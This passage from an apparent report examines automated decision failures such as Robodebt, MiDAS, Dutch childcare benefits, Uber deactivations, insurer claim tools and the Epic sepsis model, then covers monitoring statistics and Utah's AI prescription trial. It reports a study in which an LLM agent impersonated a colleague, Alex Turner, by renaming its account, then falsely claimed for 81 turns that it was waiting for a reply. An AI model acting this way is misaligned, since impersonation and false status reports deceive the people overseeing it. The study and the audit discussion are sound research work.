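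Humans were involved in this decision. In February 2018 a compliance officer ran the calculation, and officers left Amato two phone messages. Less than an hour after the second, an officer raised the debt against her. Under the department's manual, officers had to look in the file for an explanation of the discrepancy, but they could not rely on income the claimant had reported unless they verified it in a conversation with her. They had not spoken to Amato, so they could not use her figures, which turned out to be almost exactly right. When she later queried the debt, an officer doing a quality check noticed that the calculation began two weeks too early and reduced the debt to A$2,504.42, but still used averaging. Neither check was a meaningful human review, because the officers had no authority to reject the method.

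The department sent Amato three letters before it decided, all to an address she had left in 2014, and one came back. She no longer received benefits, so she had not been obliged to update her address. In September 2018 an automated process took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. She learned of the debt from her accountant the following January.

She sued in June 2019. The department then used its legal powers to request records from her employer and her bank, and received them within about two weeks. The records showed that it had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by A$486.64 over two others. The department could have requested the same records before it raised the debt.

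In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judgment that approved the first class-action settlement, Murphy (2021) put the unlawful demands at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. These debts had no legal basis, though some of the people may still have been overpaid. Another 202,000 or so members of the class action received no money from that settlement because officials had worked out their debts mostly from payslips and bank statements. In their cases, the data matching had led to a proper check.

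Newspapers and the public were criticising the scheme by the end of 2016. Murphy notes that a tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions by May 2017, but the government neither changed the method nor appealed to a court. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The scheme ended only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. In November the government conceded Amato's case.

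The government cancelled the averaged debts, promised refunds and paid A$112 million under the first settlement. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The administrators expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each, and puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had planned to collect more than A$1 billion, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*.

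Money cannot repair all the harm. Hundreds of class members wrote to the court about the settlement, many describing hardship, anxiety and the shame of being taken for welfare cheats. One mother wrote that her son had killed himself after the government demanded repayment of a debt she believed he did not owe.

### Michigan's MiDAS

The US state of Michigan had made a mistake similar to Robodebt's two years earlier. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find claimants who had concealed earnings. According to claimants who sued, the software spread the earnings an employer reported for a quarter evenly across its weeks, then compared the result with the claimant's weekly reports. Someone who worked for half the quarter and was unemployed for the rest would appear to have been earning while on benefits.

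The accusations were more serious than in Australia because MiDAS made findings of fraud as well as debt. A discrepancy triggered an online questionnaire about whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information. Claimants who did not answer within about ten days could be found guilty of fraud by default. Many had stopped claiming and no longer checked the account where the questionnaire was posted. State law added a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, plus interest, and the agency could collect it from wages and tax refunds.

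The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years, and the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported the results in 2018. In 40,195 cases the software had decided alone, and 85% of those findings were wrong. An earlier, smaller review had put that figure at 93%. Staff had been involved to some degree in the other 22,589 cases, and 44% of those findings were still wrong. In total, about 44,000 of the fraud findings, or 70%, were false.

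This is a rare comparison of decisions made with and without staff in one real programme, and it appears to favour human involvement. However, the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, so staff may have received the cases with better evidence. Even if involving staff halved the error rate, a process that falsely accuses 44 people in every 100 is indefensible. Some claimants wrongly found to have committed fraud had made honest mistakes, so the agency may still have paid them the wrong amount.

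Lawyers who represented claimants in appeals noticed the pattern, and a federal lawsuit followed in April 2015. The agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone later that year, then reversed the false ones and refunded about $21 million. The refunds did not compensate people for losing their homes or going bankrupt in the meantime. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state then agreed to pay $20 million.

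### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. From 2013 to 2019, the tax administration used a statistical model to score applications by their risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. It judged this discriminatory because the administration could have assessed the risk without using nationality.

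A separate rule made the consequences severe. The administration read the law to mean that a parent who could not prove part of the costs lost the whole year's benefit. Suppose a family received €10,000 and was supposed to add €1,000 of its own money. If it could document only €800 of its contribution, it had to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019.

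Officials decided on the applications that the model selected, so these were not automated decisions in the sense used here. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no explanation for an application's high score. The Dutch officials knew that a file had reached them because of its high score and could look for a reason to justify that score, whereas the queue for UK officials who check benefit advances includes randomly chosen requests.

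Parents knew even less. Many received demands for tens of thousands of euros without an explanation they could understand. Some who asked for their files got pages with most of the text blacked out.

By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. That number covers everyone the administration treated unjustly, including families suspected because investigators distrusted their childminding agency. The data do not separate out the families whose trouble began with the model, so it would be wrong to call all 40,000 victims of an algorithm.

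The scandal came to light through one of those investigations, into an agency in Eindhoven. A lawyer for the parents contested the decisions, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, and journalists and two members of parliament kept demanding documents. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee reported in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and officials, parliament for the legislation, and the courts for upholding the harsh reading of it. The government resigned in January 2021. Parents recognised as victims receive at least €30,000 and relief from many of their debts. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its use of nationality.

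### Uber's driver deactivations

A company can cut off a person's income too. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers in Europe for signs of fraud and low customer ratings. The suspected frauds included taking detours to increase the fare and accepting trips with no intention of completing them (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The Dutch data protection authority found that suspected fraud or a low rating automatically led to temporary deactivation of the driver's account, and that persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. Drivers earn nothing through Uber while their accounts are inactive.

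The authority found that no human was involved in these decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. It therefore held that Uber had broken the EU rule against solely automated decisions with serious effects on people. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that Uber has since stopped the violations.

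The case began when 171 French drivers took their complaints to a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) recounts that the organisation complained to the French regulator in 2020, and that the Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. The drivers needed an organisation to combine their cases, and the process took six years. The 171 are the drivers who complained, and The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that the authority has not published how many people were affected.

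Uber disputes the facts and the size of the fine. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. It also argues that few drivers were affected, since it deactivated only 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. In a statement quoted by ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company called the policies historic and "discontinued years ago".

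The figure of 126 is relevant to proportionality, but it covers only one of the triggers in one of the years. It leaves out temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which may have been far more numerous. Uber's denial about permanent deactivations is also hard to reconcile with Gore-Langton (2026), *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, which reports the company as saying that it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently by automated systems alone. This suggests that it once did, but the wording is a journalist's paraphrase and should be tested in the appeal.

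In an earlier case, four drivers took Uber to court after it permanently deactivated them for fraud. Uber answered that its software only raised the suspicion, and that two members of its risk team then had to examine other facts before confirming it. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this defence for three of the drivers because, as BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains, Uber had not shown how its staff influenced the outcome or that anyone had contacted the drivers. The court accepted this defence for the fourth, whom Uber had interviewed beforehand. Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the court's description of the reviews as not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

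The court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets entitled it to withhold all information about the automated decisions. Uber had to prove that its staff exercised judgement, and in three cases it failed to, but the ruling does not establish that staff approved every automated decision.

The fine of €824,990,000 is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, and the law allows up to 4%. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The fine would go to the state, so drivers who want compensation have to seek it themselves. A Swiss digital-rights group that helped the French complainants is preparing a class action.

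### Health insurers whose doctors signed

Two disputes about American health insurers raise the opposite question, because both companies say that a doctor made the decision.

Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to review claims for tests and treatments that patients had already received. The system checked each claim against a list of procedures and the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for them. If the diagnosis was not listed for that procedure, the system marked the claim for refusal and sent it to one of Cigna's own doctors to sign. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents in March 2023 that these doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that the company's doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the patients'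 files.

When Cigna refused a claim, it told the patient that the treatment was not medically necessary, which implies that somebody had considered that patient's needs. Cigna defended PxDx as simple sorting software for common and mostly inexpensive procedures, and said that it helped doctors get paid faster and that nobody was denied care, because the review came after treatment. The last point is correct, but a patient may still have to pay the bill. The reported times are strong evidence that review was absent but weak evidence of how many refusals were wrong, since a mismatch between test and diagnosis may be a good reason not to pay, and a doctor who read the file might often have agreed with the list.

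Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to continue, without deciding whether those claims were true.

The second dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It compares a patient leaving hospital with records of past patients and predicts how many days of nursing-home or other rehabilitation care the patient will need. UnitedHealth's Medicare plans, which insure mainly people over 65, decide when to stop paying for that care. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is a margin of about five hours, so an employee who met the target could hardly be using independent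 judgement.

The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that it let predictions from a tool called nH Predict override the patients' own doctors, and that the tool is wrong 90% of the time. UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to decide coverage. It says the tool is a guide for planning care, and that medical directors make coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria.

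The 90% figure is weak evidence of the overall error rate. It is the alleged share of refusals that were reversed when patients appealed, and the same complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those numbers, 1,000 refusals lead to two appeals and fewer than two reversals, and nobody re-examines the other 998. The true error rate could be very high or quite low. The reversal rates in *Mathews v. Eldridge* are hard to interpret for the same reason.

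In October 2024 a US Senate subcommittee published firmer evidence from UnitedHealthcare's own records. The company refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating more of the process. The additional refusals were not necessarily wrong, and the subcommittee could not establish how much the software contributed. In February 2025 the judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed two claims based on the insurance contract to proceed. Those depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that doctors and clinical staff would decide.

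### Whether the software was to blame

A sceptic could reply that most of this has little to do with artificial intelligence. Robodebt divided one number by another, and PxDx was a list. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* says Robodebt "was not technically an AI system". According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the royal commission described a set of business rules that could not depart from defined actions. A modern language model given Amato's payslips might well have detected that her earnings were uneven.

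The objection limits what the cases can prove. They provide almost no evidence of how accurate a good statistical model would be, and Michigan's 85% is not an error rate for AI. But the systems' simplicity makes the cases stronger evidence for the value of checks. Anyone with a payslip and a calculator could have shown that averaging was wrong, and tribunal members did so repeatedly, yet the scheme continued for more than two years after the last of those 29 decisions. A deployer that ignores an error in simple arithmetic is unlikely to look for a less visible one in a model with thousands of numerical weights.

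Another reply is that people caused these disasters and used software to carry them out. The Australian record strongly supports this. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a manager had intentionally misled officials in another department while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. The department that received the proposal had already advised that averaging would be unlawful, and the version that ministers approved did not mention it. In 2021, Murphy had seen little evidence that those responsible knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to assume a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The commission, with more evidence, found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people it investigated. It referred neither for prosecution because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

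The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also seems to have attributed the harm largely to causes other than automation. Only two of its 57 recommendations deal mainly with automated decisions. They call for a clear route to review, plain-language notice that a system is in use, publication of its rules for experts to examine, and a body with power to audit it. Most of the others concern legal advice, budget papers, the treatment of claimants and the duties of public servants. In the Netherlands, too, the all-or-nothing rule would have ruined families even if officials had picked every file by hand.

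But the scale came from automation, not bad management. Before Robodebt, Australian officials used averaging alongside other information and "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", according to the royal commission, as quoted by LSJ. An unlawful rule applied to a few hundred consenting people would have been a minor scandal, but the new scheme was to cover more than 850,000 cases. Officials could not have processed that many if they had to obtain payslips for each one, and the cost would have forced them to choose the cases where an overpayment was likely. Automation removed that limit, which is consistent with Huq's point about cheap state power.

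Ending one automated system also does not end the practice behind it. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) describes a related method, income apportionment, which the same benefits agency used when payslips did not line up with its reporting periods. The method attributed earnings to days people had not worked and typically led to claims that they had been overpaid. The agency stopped using it in 2020, and the Ombudsman found it unlawful in 2023.

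### Causes that recur, and how common such failures are

In both Robodebt and MiDAS, the agency treated a failure to answer a letter or an online questionnaire as proof of a debt or fraud, although the most likely explanation was often that the person had an old address on file or no longer used the account. This reverses the usual burden of proof and makes errors most likely among people who have moved, are ill or no longer deal with the agency. A deployer can cheaply remove this cause of error by not acting against someone until it has confirmed contact or obtained the missing records itself, as Amato's department eventually did.

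In most of these cases, someone was present who could have stopped the error but lacked the means. Australian compliance officers had no authority to reject averaging, Dutch officials had no explanation of the score, and Cigna's doctors reportedly had no time. Amato's case did have a human in the loop, so the lawyer quoted by IDM was too simple in summing up the Robodebt report as "There should have been a human in the loop". The experiments on reviewers also suggest that having a human in the loop is not enough, though they mostly tested people who were free to disagree with the machine.

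Corrections also helped only the people who appealed. Each Australian who won at the tribunal escaped a debt, but the department kept sending the same demand to others even though it had what it needed to fix the fault for everyone. The royal commission therefore recommended a system for bringing significant tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials.

Money may explain why, since the Australian and Michigan agencies collected what they wrongly claimed, and an insurer keeps what it does not pay. Their errors therefore looked like savings until a court intervened. Uber fits this pattern less well because it has no obvious gain from removing an honest driver, although replacing one may cost it little.

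The features these cases share may have caused the failures, but nobody can tell that from failures alone. Banks and tax offices also act when people don't reply, and most organisations want to save money. To show that these features are dangerous, researchers would have to find them less often in systems that work well, and royal commissions don't investigate those systems.

For the same reason, the cases don't show how often such systems fail. Six notorious systems would be alarming if only 20 organisations automated such decisions, but much less so if 20,000 did, and no one has a reliable count. The cases are also an unrepresentative sample of failures. They involved large numbers of people, faults that a journalist could explain in a sentence, and victims who found a lawyer, a union or a human rights group. A system that wrongly rejected a few hundred job applicants would probably leave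 no public record, because none of the applicants would know about the others.

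## Measurements of systems in use: failure under changed conditions and missing monitoring

Robodebt's arithmetic was wrong from the start. Other systems pass fair tests but fail later because the people they assess have changed, or fail in a new office because its cases differ from those in the tests. A single inspection of the software won't reveal these errors, so someone has to keep measuring how it performs.

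### Why systems fail outside their tests

Engineers call a system brittle if small changes in its surroundings cause large errors. One common cause is distribution shift. Suppose a lender trains a model when most applicants earn a salary, and the model learns that a month without income predicts default. Ten years later, many applicants are freelancers whose clients pay them every few months. The unchanged model rejects them although they repay as reliably as anyone else.

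A system may also rely on a cue that matched the right answer in its training data only by accident. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a model to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from two sources. About 34% of the X-rays from one source showed the disease, against about 1% from the other. A model could tell the sources apart almost perfectly, apparently helped by the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. Knowing the source would let a model guess fairly well whether a patient had pneumonia without examining the lungs. The pneumonia model's AUC, the measure of ranking used for the pretrial risk tools, was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two sources but 0.82 on X-rays from a third. Tests on only the first two sources would have missed the problem, because the cue still worked there.

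Language models are also sensitive to wording. In 2025 Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues at MIT altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts, for instance by adding typing errors, extra spaces or hesitant phrases. The models they tested became 7 to 9% more likely to advise patients to look after themselves at home. Those models are now out of date, but a deployer still has to test its current model this way, because the errors would affect people who write hesitantly or in a second language.

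A supplier can also change a model that the deployer rents. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and found that the share of its programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. The newer version had mostly just added formatting marks around the code, which a human reader would ignore but which prevented a computer from running it. Quality can drop even without a new version. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that three faults in its servers had degraded answers from its Claude models over several weeks. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to one model. The company's evaluations had not detected the decline that users were complaining about.

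### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model sold by Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, to score patients' risk of sepsis. The model alerted clinicians, who decided on treatment, so it did not make automated decisions. But it is the best-known case of a widely used medical model that did much worse in an outside test than its developer had reported.

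Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published that test in 2021. They applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong's team measured 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly.

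The news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, and begun advising hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. Relying on antibiotic orders was a problem because a doctor who orders them often already suspects an infection. In 2024, a second Michigan team found that the original model ranked patients well when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but did about as well as a coin toss when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

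Training on local patients is a sensible response to distribution shift, but the revised model's accuracy can then differ from one hospital to another. A good result at one hospital is weak evidence of how well another hospital's version works, so each hospital has to measure the accuracy of its own version.

### Recent failures

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to score welfare applications and help decide which ones officials should investigate. An early version wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, so the developers adjusted the weights in the training data until the gap nearly disappeared. But when the city piloted the model on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, according to a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review* and Lighthouse Reports. Laboratory tests had not predicted this result,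 but the city found the problem in the pilot and abandoned the model before adopting it.

Agents can make a mistake early in a task and continue without correcting it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

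Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs by groups of agents. The first error typically came less than a fifth of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. They also searched the raw logs of 58 runs of one system. In 26 of those runs, a content filter had shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

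These runs were on research benchmarks, and a language model annotated them, so the percentages are not failure rates for agents at work in a benefits office. The results do suggest that a deployer should log each run, because a log would make it obvious that the software had made up an answer after a crash. Someone who checks only final answers would have no sign of this.

### How to monitor a system

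A council that lets software decide claims for housing support first has to choose what counts as an error. Complaints are a poor measure, because people who don't know about a mistake can't complain about it. Agreement with staff is not much better if staff see the software's answer first. The council might instead count a decision as wrong if a trained official, with the full file and a phone call to the claimant, would have decided differently.

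Staff then draw a random sample from all the decisions, including approvals and refusals that nobody appealed. In the most expensive step, officials decide each sampled case again without seeing the software's result, and a second official settles doubtful ones.

With the correct answers in hand, the council can compare error rates between groups, counting wrongful refusals separately from wrongful payments.

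Before the results arrive, the council also needs to set the error rate that will trigger an alarm. Otherwise, managers may explain away one bad month after another. Finally, it must decide who may stop the system and how staff will handle claims while it is off.

Tests of British police software found large racial differences in false matches, but the police were able to reverse the change made in response. The software compares a suspect's photograph with images in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory found that, at one setting, it returned false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Police chiefs then raised the threshold for a match. The *Guardian* reported in December 2025 that they reversed the change about a month later, because the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56%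 to 14% and forces complained of losing leads.

### How many decisions to audit

Suppose the council's software normally gets 2% of decisions wrong, and the council wants to know if the rate rises to 3%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it happens. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. If *p*₀ is the normal error rate and *p*₁ the higher one, the number of decisions to audit is approximately

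*n* = [1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

1.645 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. With rates of 0.02 and 0.03, the top of the fraction is about 0.14 and the bottom is 0.0001, so the council must audit about 1,400 decisions. It would expect 28 errors among them at the old rate and 42 at the new one, and should raise the alarm at 37 or more.

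At five minutes each, 1,400 audits take about 117 hours, which is modest for a council that makes 100,000 decisions a year. Delay is a bigger problem, because at 100 audits a month, staff need 14 months to collect the sample, and by then the extra errors will have affected nearly 1,200 people. Staff can detect large failures much sooner, since a rise from 2% to 6% takes only about 120 audits to detect.

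Small groups are harder to protect because a random sample includes few of their claims. If 5% of claimants are disabled, a sample of 1,400 claims will include about 70 from disabled people, with one or two errors among them at the normal rate of 2%. To detect a rise to 3%, the council has to audit 1,400 claims from disabled people.

Rising error rates take longer to detect when auditors miss many of the errors. If auditors notice only 40% of them, the recorded error rate rises from 0.8% to 1.2%, and the council needs about 3,500 audits to detect the change. Frequent testing also increases the chance of a false alarm. A council that runs a separate test every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 46% chance of at least one in a year.

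### Errors with no recorded outcome

Audits are expensive, so many deployers wait to find mistakes through outcomes, such as loan defaults or new staff leaving. This information arrives late. If loans usually go bad in their second year, this year's defaults measure the model the lender used when it approved those loans, which may be several versions old.

Operators get no outcome data on people the system refused, and this selective-labels problem can get worse over time if the system keeps learning. Suppose a lender's model starts refusing nurses by mistake. Few nurses then get loans, so the lender collects little evidence of nurses repaying that could correct the mistake in the next version of the model. The default rate among approved borrowers may even fall, which would make the lender's monthly report look good despite the mistake.

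A lender can find these errors by approving a small random share of the people its model would refuse. If the model would refuse 10,000 applicants, and the lender approves 200 of them at random and 150 repay, then about 75% of the refusals, or 7,500, are probably mistaken, give or take six percentage points. The lender loses money on the 50 who default. Few people would accept the same method for releasing prisoners or stopping medical treatment. A deployer can instead have independent experts decide a sample of the refused cases again, or look for outcomes elsewhere, such as whether a rejected borrower repaid another lender.

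A correct warning can also prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to treat a patient who then never develops sepsis, a simple count will include the alert as a false alarm.

### How much monitoring organisations do

Since the Epic study, hospitals have had more reason than most organizations to check their models. In January 2025 Paige Nong and colleagues reported on a 2023 survey in which 65% of American hospitals said they used predictive models. Of those, 61% said they had evaluated their models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% said they had checked for bias. These figures are self-reported, and some hospitals may have evaluated their models only once, so the share that measure errors continuously is probably lower.

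The best survey of agents in use is *Measuring Agents in Production*, published by Melissa Pan and colleagues in December 2025. It drew on 306 practitioners and focused on 86 systems that organisations were using or piloting. Teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results in 74% of cases, and 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. So most of these organisations had not let their agents run unsupervised. But judging whether an answer looks right does not measure an error rate, and the experiments on reviewers suggest that such checks may miss many errors. Participation was also voluntary, so careless deployers may be underrepresented.

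Audits by public bodies suggest that legal duties to test are easy to ignore. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit and publish the results. When the city's enforcement agency looked at 32 companies, it found one problem. In December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors reported finding at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. Even a company that complies may not learn whether its tool rejects good candidates, because the required audit only compares how often the tool selects people from different groups.

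In 2023 NIST, the American standards agency, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that calls for monitoring plans covering users' reports, appeals, overrides and how to take a system out of service. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, compared standards that apply to drug development and concluded that they broadly agree on the need for monitoring but seldom explain how to reconstruct what an AI agent did between its instructions and its answer. A company can therefore meet such a standard and still be unable to find out why its agent refused someone.

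### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether measurements can justify letting an AI renew prescriptions without a human. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask a chatbot from the company Doctronic to renew a prescription. State law normally reserves this job for licensed professionals, but Utah can temporarily waive such rules for an AI company. The trial covers about 190 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the trial is meant to help patients who cannot easily get a renewal because doctors are scarce or appointments are expensive.

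The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, finds the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It then recommends renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the patient to a doctor. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out the state's plan to withdraw physician review in three phases. In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In phase two, the AI issues the renewal and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards. In phase three, clinicians check only a random sample. Each move to the next phase depends on the results of the one before.

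The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes several safeguards that earlier cases lacked. Before using the service, patients must acknowledge a notice that they are dealing with AI, which must also include where to complain. Doctronic reports every month how many requests the AI accepted and refused, and how often physicians agreed. The state office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

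TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a physician, who considered this appropriate 69% of the time and overly cautious the rest. For every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

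| What the AI did | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 66 | 6 (wanted more information first) |
| Passed the patient to a physician | 19 | 9 (thought it overly cautious) |

In most of the disagreements the AI was overcautious, which is safer because the patient is sent to a doctor, as would have happened without the AI. The six in the top row matter more, because those renewals would go out in phase three. A second physician reviewed them, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the AI's recommended renewals. That leaves about two requests in 100 that neither approved on the information available.

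The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second physician saw only the cases where the first had disagreed, so a second opinion could turn disagreement into agreement but never the reverse. A fair test would also send a random sample of the agreed cases to a second physician. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, makes a more useful comparison. It reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, some of the disagreement reflects ordinary differences between doctors.

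The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a recent stomach bleed, the physicians might not have known about it either. The state has since commissioned an independent evaluation. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), officials weighed the benefits of requiring access to patients' existing medical records against how little information clinicians often have when they renew a prescription. That is the right comparison for deciding whether the AI is an improvement, but a renewal based on weak information can be unsafe whether the AI or a clinician makes it.

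Agreement between physicians and the AI also doesn't measure patients' health. About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that nobody alerts a patient's regular doctor to a renewal, although it appears in a shared medication history. Harm may therefore be slow to surface, since a doctor who treats a side effect months later may not connect it with the chatbot.

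Utah has tightened the test for leaving phase one. Under the original plan, described by Healthesystems, physicians would review renewals in advance for only the first 250 patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* now require 250 renewals within each group of medications, and the office's approval, before that group can advance. This means blood thinners can't advance on the strength of a long record with blood pressure tablets. Still, 250 renewals is a small sample for detecting rare harms. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%.

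The trial's strongest critics are doctors. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the trial only after it had begun, and in April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for its immediate suspension. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement, because a patient may have developed side effects or no longer need the drug. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The American College of Physicians also objects to any renewal without a physician's review at the time.

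State officials refused to suspend the trial because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That answers the safety objection to phase one, but not the objection to what follows it. The officials did, however, set up a working group with the board and remove two drugs from the list, including a treatment for irregular heartbeats. Some supporters attribute the opposition to doctors' fear for their incomes, but even if that is partly true, it doesn't make Smith's example wrong.

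Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania does not oppose AI prescribing but thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Doctronic's only published study at that point had tested a different task, diagnosis, and found that its system matched doctors in 80% of 500 online consultations. Michelle Mello of Stanford worries about "scope creep", in which a supplier changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received. She also finds the contract unclear on Doctronic's responsibility if an error injures a patient. The state now specifies in its published answers that patients keep all their legal remedies and that a licensed physician's name appears on every prescription. This arrangement could create another moral crumple zone, depending on how much that physician actually sees in phase three.

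The trial was still in phase one in August 2026, seven months after it began, though the company said in July that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. All the published results therefore come from a system in which a doctor reviews the AI's recommendations first. They are good evidence that those recommendations resemble the ones the company's physicians make, but they can't show how patients fare without that review. The trial's initial term ran until October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the state.

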